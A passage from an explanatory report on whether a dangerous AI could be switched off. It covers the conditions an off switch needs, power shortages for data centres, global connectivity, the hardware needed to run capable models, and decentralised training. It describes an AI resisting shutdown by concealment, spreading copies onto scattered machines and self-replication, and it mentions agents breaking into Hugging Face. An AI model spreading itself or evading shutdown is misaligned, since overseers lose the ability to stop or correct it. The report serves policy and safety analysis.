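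One recent case goes directly against the disagreement argument, because two models were shut off without anyone building a consensus first. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone had shown a way around their safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified, but it could not sort its users by nationality, and by the next day it had shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes.

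In its essay, MIRI had called it unclear what would happen if a president told every AI laboratory to shut down immediately. The June order is a partial and encouraging answer, but it was an easy case. The company was American and ran the models on servers it could control, and the models did not resist. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic also kept the weights, and by 1 July it had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Disagreement is a much bigger obstacle when the copies are in several countries, because no single government can give the order. Even inside the United States, officials could not lawfully cut an AI's electricity at short notice, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

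### What an off switch needs in order to work

Sienicki and Sienicki approach the problem from the other side, by asking what has to be true for an off switch to succeed. They name three conditions:

- people identify the danger in time;
- it lies in parts of the system that they can reach;
- they can interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard.

Concealment undermines the first condition, dispersal the second and dependence the third. Disagreement undermines another condition from the paper's longer list, that somebody has effective authority to act. All of these conditions can be met, and the paper describes switching off a model on known hardware as a practical and effective safeguard.

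All four conditions have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice they are not independent. The later people notice a dangerous AI, the more copies it will have made and the more businesses will rely on it, so the other conditions become harder to meet.

Stopping the AI may also leave its effects in place. If it has already sent out false instructions, or sold a design to someone who is building it, the effects will continue after its servers are shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system does not have to outperform people at everything to be this hard to deal with. Specialised software can be enough if it is widely used and in an important position. They caution that this does not show such software could cause human extinction, which would need a much longer chain of failures.

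Automatic limits can shut a system down at a warning sign, before anyone understands what is wrong. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. The authorities could then shut the chips down by withholding the message, without tracking down each machine. This would not affect chips already sold without the feature, and governments would still have to agree to require the feature and decide who sends the message.

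## How far shortages of power and connections slow the deployment of AI

Companies that want to run more AI complain that they can't get enough electricity. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has told the US Congress much the same. Both men would gain from faster permits and cheaper power, so their complaints need checking against the figures.

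### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Our World in Data also cites a much higher estimate of 788 terawatt-hours from the Energy Institute and S&P Global, but it includes cryptocurrency mining.

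Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more, while the world's total use grew by 3%. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with the AI-focused ones using three times as much as in 2025.

Forecasts that extend recent trends are higher. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that American industry used on average in 2025. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours is equivalent to an average of 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI. Data centres rarely run at full power, which explains some of the difference, but the IEA also expects shortages to slow construction. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for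 the agency, says the IEA's central forecast has barely changed since 2025, despite the investment boom, because of bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's full report, adds that the only significant revision was to lower the fastest-growth scenario for the next few years. The IEA thinks these limits will ease later and that growth after 2030 could exceed its forecast.

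National forecasts are less settled. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use nearly 12% of American electricity by 2030, about six times their share in 2018 (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). NERC, the body that monitors the reliability of North American grids, expects summer peak demand to rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years. That is 69% more growth than it projected a year earlier. But PJM, the largest American grid operator, which serves an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, lowered its forecast of demand growth in January 2026, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. This uncertainty makes it easy for planners to build too much or too little.

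### Why new supply takes years

A developer that wants to connect a large power plant to an American grid first applies to the grid operator. The operator simulates the grid at its busiest hour with the new plant attached. If the plant would overload a line or transformer, the operator quotes the developer a price for the upgrade. If the developer still wants to go ahead, it gets a second study and a second quote, for the physical connection. The two sides sign an agreement and start on the upgrades only after that.

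American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to get from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research that Osmonbekov cites. In 2005 the median wait for a connection was less than 20 months.

Grid operators take connection requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers file many for projects they don't intend to build. Some ask to connect the same project in several places to see which is cheapest. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000, according to Works in Progress. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may be removed from the plan, and the operator has to redo the studies of every project behind it. This raised one wind farm's share of the upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started operating.

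Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems. In October 2025, data centres with a total demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to connect to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas. The record demand from all of ERCOT's customers combined was then 85.9 gigawatts. Much of the data centre capacity in the queue will never be built, so the queue's length reflects how easy it is to apply more than how much computing companies will build.

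The five-year median is for power plants, not data centres, which an existing grid may be able to supply without a new plant. Kathryn Burke of the insurance broker Marsh told Osmonbekov that companies typically ask for their power within two years. She expects 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for, though this is one broker's prediction rather than a count of late projects.

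The likeliest result of a shortage is delay rather than blackouts, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably.

Equipment is slow to arrive too. Buyers wait two to three years for a large transformer and about five for a gas turbine, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are wary of building new factories for a boom that might end. (Data centres were not the direct cause of the rush for turbines, since other uses of electricity are growing as well.)

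Some delays and cancellations come from local opposition rather than shortages of equipment. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 data-centre projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. In November, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026).

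### Is there too little electricity, or is it in the wrong place?

Writers who think power is short disagree about whether the problem is generating electricity or delivering it. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* attributes the shortage to energy production. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Mytton, in *AI's power problem*, also locates the limit in delivery, and adds that headlines often treat a giant campus as if it used its full power from the first day, when it fills up over years.

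Evidence from grid operators seems to support the production view. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025 PJM held an auction to pay power plants to be available in future, but could not buy as much capacity as it expected to need.

But the connection queue causes part of that shortage. PJM's auction cost $14.7 billion, compared with $2.2 billion the year before, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to join its grid. According to Works in Progress, the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of those projects had been connected. Across the United States, about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage are waiting for connections, more than twice the capacity already installed. Most may never get built, but developers clearly want to build power stations.

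The shortage also lasts only a few hours at a time. Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, so 42% of ERCOT's capacity was idle half the time in 2024. If data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down during those busy hours, the American grid would free up 76 gigawatts of capacity, according to Ostrovsky. A data centre that normally runs at full power could make that cut, equal to about 22 hours of its normal use, by running at half power for 44 hours a year.

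So for the United States in 2026, delivery looks like the better explanation, but that may change. If demand grows as fast as in the higher forecasts, it will fill the spare hours, and a gas plant whose owner orders its turbines today won't run until about 2031.

The problem also differs by country. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there considered electricity a "solved problem".

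### Gas turbines, flexible demand and other places

The most direct way to avoid the queue is to build a power plant at the data centre. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, less than some hospitals and universities use. The company brought in 422 megawatts of gas turbines rather than wait. According to Ostrovsky, xAI took 122 days to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online. But the turbines reportedly had no pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby districts.

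Many developers would like to power their data centres with on-site gas plants. Kauf puts American plans for such plants at 47 gigawatts, but satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

One reason for the gap is that an isolated plant needs spare machines, because it has no grid to cover for a broken turbine. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a one-gigawatt campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Those turbines come from the same factories, with the same five-year waiting list. The agency therefore doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole, even though it worked well for one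 early buyer.

These plants could cover less than half of the new demand, so most of it still has to be met through the grid. The IEA's forecast implies that data centres will need an average of about 53 gigawatts more in 2030 than in 2025. Allowing for the spare machines, 15 to 27 gigawatts of turbines could reliably supply about 9 to 21 gigawatts, or between a sixth and two-fifths of the increase. The share is probably towards the lower end, because new data centres will need more power at their peak than on average and some of the turbines are already running.

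A company can also get connected sooner by accepting a non-firm connection, under which the utility connects the data centre before finishing the upgrades but can interrupt its supply when the grid is strained. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Osmonbekov that some data centres may have to choose between such a deal and years of waiting. Batteries would make the interruptions easier to manage, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. But Ostrovsky points out that if cutting demand at peak times were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

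Companies can also build data centres where more power is available. Developers plan more than 6 gigawatts of data centres in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia is the fastest-growing market. But within the United States, they haven't gone far in search of spare power. According to Kauf, 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction there are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Operators can also split one training job between several sites, each with a smaller power connection.

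### Power or chips?

The growth in AI computing capacity suggests that the industry has not run out of electricity. If power were the bottleneck, extra chips would sit idle. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to that work.

Chips have become more efficient, so computing can grow faster than the power it needs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Since computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, the power available to AI chips must have grown about 1.9-fold (2.6 ÷ 1.4), even though almost everyone in the industry was complaining about power at the time. The size of the largest single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

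This doesn't prove that power was plentiful, because capacity might have tripled or quadrupled if connections had been easier to get. Some projects are late. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should eventually draw 1.2 gigawatts and had about 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026. A campus that size would take time to fill in any case.

Chip sales are better evidence, because they show what companies can use as well as what they have. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and soon becomes outdated, so few companies would want one they couldn't plug in. Epoch AI reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, even though supply is growing very quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, with twice the total computing power. If power were a tighter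 limit than chip supply everywhere, unsold chips would be piling up.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. The IEA forecasts a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, and customers wait one to two years for it.

This suggests that the supply of chips and memory still limits the industry as a whole, while power limits many individual sites. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies order chips long before a building is ready, so a wave of late power connections might not leave chips idle until a year or two later. In a Goldman Sachs report, the bank's Jason Tofsky said he expects power to be "probably the forever bottleneck". He runs the bank's digital infrastructure deals business, so he has an interest in persuading investors that more infrastructure is needed. A group of Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck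 than people think.

The main reason to expect power shortages to slow AI less than chip shortages is financial. Energy will probably account for only about 20% of spending on data-centre construction up to 2030, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. A company that has paid for the chips can therefore pay far more than the usual price for electricity and still make a profit. It can't solve a chip shortage so easily by paying more, because its competitors are bidding for the same chips.

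China has plenty of electricity, so it provides a rough test of whether power is the main limit on AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world by that measure. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but a lack of power in China cannot easily explain the gap.

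### Who is offline

Deploying AI requires both computing capacity and a way for people to reach it. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, counting anyone who goes online by any means, and that 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

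The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, counts more people as offline than the ITU does because it includes only those who use mobile internet on their own device as connected, which excludes people who borrow a relative's phone. By this measure, 4.8 billion people are connected and about 3.4 billion aren't, according to *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες mobile internet* (Kornaraki, 2026) in the Greek edition of HuffPost.

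Most people who don't use the internet live within range of a mobile signal. The ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, the first type of mobile network that was much use for the web. The remaining 3% is about 250 million people. Even if all of them are offline, they make up roughly one in eight of the people who don't use the internet.

The usage gap, the GSMA's term for the difference between coverage and use, is widest in Africa. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans, but only 28% use it on their own devices, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). Africans who have coverage but don't use it outnumber those without coverage by eight to one.

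Several things keep people offline once they have a signal.

- **Price.** The typical mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income worldwide. In the least developed countries it costs 6.1%, three times the 2% that the ITU treats as affordable.
- **Devices.** In low-income countries 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with more than 95% in rich ones. GSMA (2026) warns that the cost of smartphone components is now soaring, which will make this worse.
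- **Skills and language.** Many people can't read well or have never learned to use the internet, and many find little online in their own language or about the place where they live.

These barriers affect some groups more than others. In low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet, and women are 14% less likely than men, according to GSMA figures published by Devex, a news site about international development.

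Electricity is a barrier too, though a smaller one for phones than for data centres. Hundreds of millions of people have no electricity at home, and many more have it for only part of the day. A phone needs so little that its owner can charge it at a shop or from a small solar panel. But a mobile mast needs power day and night, and the phone company has to supply it where the grid is absent or unreliable. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) therefore discusses access to reliable energy together with gaps in network coverage.

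The share of a country's people who use the internet limits how many can use a chatbot themselves. In low-income countries, that share is about one in three. Worldwide, far fewer people use chatbots than could. Roughly 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, while more than 5 billion are online and don't. Some of them use other chatbots, particularly in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Even so, better networks would not change much for people who are already online but don't use ChatGPT, and they outnumber people without a connection by more than two to one.

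### What a chatbot needs from a connection

A slow connection is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. A fast model might write 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read. In the usual encoding an English character takes one byte, so the stream comes to

100 tokens × 4 bytes = 400 bytes a second

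or 3.2 kilobits a second. A dial-up modem of the late 1990s could carry about 17 times that. Hindi and many other languages take up to three bytes for each character, and a chat app sends some extra data of its own, but the total is still small for any 3G network. What the user types is smaller still.

The amount of data matters as well as the speed, because people on low incomes often pay by the gigabyte. According to the ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The table shows how long those amounts would last for different uses of AI. The data rates for speech and video are typical values, and actual rates vary between apps.

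| Use | Bytes a second | 3.4 GB lasts | 20 GB lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text at 100 tokens a second | 400 | 98 days | 19 months |
| Compressed speech | 3,000 | 13 days | 11 weeks |
| Low-quality video | 125,000 | 7.6 hours | 44 hours |
| High-definition video | 625,000 | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |

These times assume continuous use. Someone with 3.4 gigabytes could receive text from a chatbot nonstop for a month and have two-thirds of the allowance left. The allowance would also cover an hour or two of speech a day, which could help people who can't read.

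Mobile networks do limit AI that relies on streaming video. Glasses that streamed what their wearer saw to a data centre, even at low quality and for only eight hours a day, would use up the average mobile user's monthly data in a day in a poor country and in less than a week in a rich one. A robot or vehicle with several cameras would need far more. Sending everything over a mobile network would be expensive even in countries where 5G, the newest widespread generation, reaches 86% of people, and in low-income countries it reaches only 4%. Engineers get round this limit by processing most of the images on the machine itself.

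### Who waits, and for how long

Because computing capacity is growing so fast, it can reach a planned level only a few months late even when many projects are delayed. Suppose that capacity would grow 2.6-fold in a year if every project opened on schedule, but half of the new capacity is late. Capacity then ends the year at 1.8 times its starting level. If it grows at the normal 2.6-fold rate the next year, it reaches the level planned for the first year about four and a half months late.

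A shortage that continues is much more serious. If half of the planned growth fails to appear every year, capacity grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. After three years it is about 6 times its starting level instead of nearly 18, and it needs almost two more years to reach 18. The measured growth of 2.6-fold already includes any past delays, so these figures only illustrate the possible scale of the effect and do not estimate how much shortages have slowed growth so far. Late grid connections plausibly set the industry as a whole back by months, and the delay could reach a couple of years if turbines, transformers and memory all stay scarce to the end of the decade.

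Ordinary chatbot users will hardly notice a shortage of power for data centres. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional web search with simple AI-generated text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. The energy needed for any given task has also been falling at least tenfold each year. Agents, video generation and long chains of reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so these are the uses that companies have to ration or charge more for when capacity is short. Training the largest models is also vulnerable to shortages because it needs so much power at once.

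Companies that arrive late wait longest for power. A firm with land, a working grid connection and turbines on order can keep expanding, while a newcomer in northern Virginia or Texas joins the back of the queue. Countries with spare power and access to chips may gain some of the business that moves elsewhere because of these delays.

People who are offline face a much longer delay. The share of the world's population using the internet rose from 74% to 76% between 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the remaining 24% would take twelve years to get online, and probably longer, since the people still offline tend to be the poorest and the hardest to reach. More electricity for data centres would not shorten this delay, because these people would still need a phone they can afford.

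## How much hardware a capable AI needs, and how scattered it can be

Power shortages delay companies that want to run hundreds of thousands of chips, but one copy of a trained model needs only a few chips. Whether a machine can run it depends mostly on the machine's memory and rarely on electricity.

### Fitting a model into memory

A chip can calculate quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. Their size is easy to work out:

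memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights file. Developers often publish parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. *GLM-5.2* (Newkirk, 2026) describes a leading Chinese open-weight model with 753 billion parameters and a 1.51-terabyte file, which works out to about 2 bytes per parameter.

People who run models on small machines usually round each parameter to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, or half a byte. This rounding, called quantisation, makes the model slightly less accurate and cuts its size to a quarter. A model with a trillion parameters then takes about 500 gigabytes, and one with 30 billion takes about 15.

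The H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the eight-chip DGX H100 server described earlier has 640 gigabytes. The server can hold a trillion-parameter model and draws about as much power as eight American homes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), and would need three of these servers. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a single gaming graphics card.

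| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Copying at 1 gigabit a second | Copying at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One gaming card | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 753 billion (GLM-5.2) | 377 GB | One eight-chip server | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | One eight-chip server | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Three eight-chip servers | 3 hours | 31 hours |

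The slower connection in the table is an ordinary home one, so sending even one of the largest open-weight models to another continent takes a day or two and requires no special equipment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models' success rate in simplified tests of self-replication had risen steeply since 2023, but that no model had been seen attempting it spontaneously.

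A running model also needs memory for its notes on the conversation so far, which engineers call the cache, and for the software around it. In a study from August 2025, Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for the cache of a 6,000-word conversation and 2 for the software. It also used 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, because 4-bit formats store some extra numbers. A 30-billion-parameter model then takes

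16 + 7 + 2 = 25 gigabytes

That fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a 32-gigabyte gaming card that cost under $2,500 at the time, but is slightly too large for its 24-gigabyte predecessor. Long chains of reasoning need more memory. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes, and the total no longer fits on the RTX 5090 unless the owner also compresses the cache.

Some newer models need less memory. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which can run in 18 gigabytes of memory, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token. This also makes it fast, because a chip has to read every parameter a token uses in order to write that token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second from its memory, so a model that uses all 15 gigabytes of its weights for every token can write at most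 120 tokens a second.

The weights can even stay on a disk. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. A good solid-state drive reads perhaps 10 gigabytes a second, so reading the 15 gigabytes needed for each token takes a second and a half. That is much too slow for a chatbot or a hacker, but it means that memory limits how fast a model runs more than who can run it.

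### How good a model on one gaming card is

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how long models that fit on one gaming card take to match the scores of frontier models. For each period, the researchers picked the best open-weight models small enough for the best card then on sale. They fitted one line to those models' scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the average gap between the two lines in months.

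The small models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months behind on MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects. On an index that combines several tests, they were 6.3 months behind. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months.

It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena, the only one of the four without a fixed set of questions, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *How far behind are open models?* offers better evidence from 17 benchmarks and covers open-weight models of every size. It put them 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers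 can't train on.

Later scores give a rough update on how far smaller models lag the frontier. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, suggests a longer lag. A hosted 35-billion-parameter model scored 144.9 on the index in February 2026, a level the frontier had reached about 11 months before. The index is uncertain by several points, and since Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises 14 points a year, an error of 4 points would change the lag by more than three months.

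By August some small models had almost caught up with very large open ones. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reports that this 27-billion-parameter model came within one point of GLM-5.2 and of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests. On the new version, the same Qwen model scores 20, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less capable current models, scores 28. Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on one GPU, according to Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

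A model on one card can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the leading open-weight models as the time since a proprietary model first reached their scores. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. So the best guess for a model on one gaming card in late 2026 is still a lag of eight months to a year on public tests, and longer for work the tests don't capture.

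Small models are weakest on factual knowledge. On a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts, and Artificial Analysis found that longer reasoning couldn't make up for it. But on tests of agent work, such as completing tasks with software tools, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 scored 46. An AI with an internet connection can look facts up, so its poor recall might not be much of a handicap. Its tendency to make up answers would probably be a more serious problem, because a long task gives it many chances to act on something false.

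Hacking is the skill most relevant to an AI spreading without permission. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model at hacking tasks. If it is about as large as GLM-5.2, one eight-chip server can run it.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier AI capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, a model as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would, in theory, run on a gaming graphics card by about the summer of 2027.

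### How many machines there are, and who owns them

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so the total is now probably near 40 million. That would be equivalent to five million servers with eight H100s each, and each server could hold a trillion-parameter model. These figures measure computing power rather than physical chips, and one new chip can count for several old ones. For example, the roughly 800,000 chips that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, Epoch AI reports.

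Very few owners control most of this hardware. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites research finding that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. The hardware is less concentrated by site than by owner. At the end of 2025, the largest sites held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world total.

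If universities, smaller companies and smaller governments own just 1% of the total, they still have the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, or 50,000 eight-chip servers.

Gaming cards are harder to count. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has well over 100 million users a month. If 3% of them have a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, that is three or four million cards. Some laptops, including some of Apple's MacBooks, can also run models of this size, so there might be ten million or more suitable personal machines. This is a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth than Epoch AI's remark that such models are accessible to billions of people, since most people can't afford a $2,500 graphics card.

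Private people in nearly every country own these machines, and no government has a list of the owners. A card like this draws about 575 watts, which any wall socket can supply. But it does perhaps only a quarter as much work as an H100, so four million cards would equal about a million H100s, or 2 to 3% of the world's AI computing power. Orders to a dozen companies could therefore turn off most of the world's AI computing power and still leave millions of machines able to run a capable model.

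### Training with slow connections

Training is much harder to scatter, because the chips have to pool their results after every step. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and updates of 2 bytes for each, or 200 gigabytes a step. A server with eight ports of 800 gigabits a second can send that in a quarter of a second. Over a line of 100 megabits a second, it takes

200 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 0.1 gigabits a second = 16,000 seconds

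or about 4.4 hours. A run of 100,000 steps would spend 51 years on these exchanges alone.

Decentralised training means training one model on hardware at several distant sites, joined by ordinary or long-distance links. The obvious way to make it practical is to exchange results less often. If the sites exchange them only every 100 steps, traffic falls a hundredfold and the 51 years become six months.

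Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then send each other the total change they have made to the weights, and all of them apply the average:

new weights = old weights + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

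Here d₁ to d_N are the changes made at N sites since the last exchange. The full method also carries over some momentum from earlier exchanges. The sites worked alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because each copy of the model drifts in its own direction and averaging the drifted copies gives a worse model than training them in step. Training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as much computing power as training at one to get the same result. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that they would need about six times as much.

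Other methods reduce how much data the sites have to send. Sites can round the updates to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. They can also send one part of the model while training the others. Combining several of these methods has cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with exchanging everything at every step.

DiLoCo needs enough memory at every site to hold the whole model, which rules out gaming cards for large models. The company Pluralis Research instead splits the model's layers among machines, which pass intermediate results along a chain. These machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data they pass on but quadruples the calculations they do in between.

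*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for each other. Google's team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, while conventional training needed 198. The resulting models averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

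Decoupled DiLoCo can also keep training when hardware fails. In simulations with frequent failures, it spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. In other tests, researchers disabled whole groups of chips, and the run continued without them and added them back when they recovered. Cutting the power to one site would stop a conventional training run, but would only slow one that used a system like this.

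But these were Google's own data centres. Even 0.84 gigabits a second is 14 times the typical home upload speed, and a model of 12 billion parameters is tiny compared with frontier models.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Large companies have a strong reason to split training across several sites, because it is difficult to find several gigawatts of power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of new fibre would join the sites in a ring.

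Ten gigawatts could power about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could do 5 × 10²⁸ calculations, 100 times as many as for Grok 4 and enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The plan uses ordinary training, in which the sites exchange results after every step, so it doesn't depend on DiLoCo. The chips would finish a step about every 5 seconds. To lose no more than 5% of the time to exchanges, the sites would have to complete each one in a quarter of a second.

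Light travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so the obstacle is the amount of data, not the distance. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The plan has drawbacks besides its cost. More links mean more things can break, the software is harder to write, and the company needs permits from many states. A future training method might also need faster communication than the fibre can provide. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to join sites only when they have no alternative, probably for training runs of 10 gigawatts or more. Some companies are already preparing to join sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several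 neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Scattering sites this way gets around a shortage of power, but it doesn't hide the project. The smallest of the 23 sites would use as much power as a large town, one company would own them all, and digging thousands of kilometres of trenches along major roads is hard to do in secret. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee AI computing, told the publication Transformer that fears of losing track of such projects were overstated.

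### Training over the open internet

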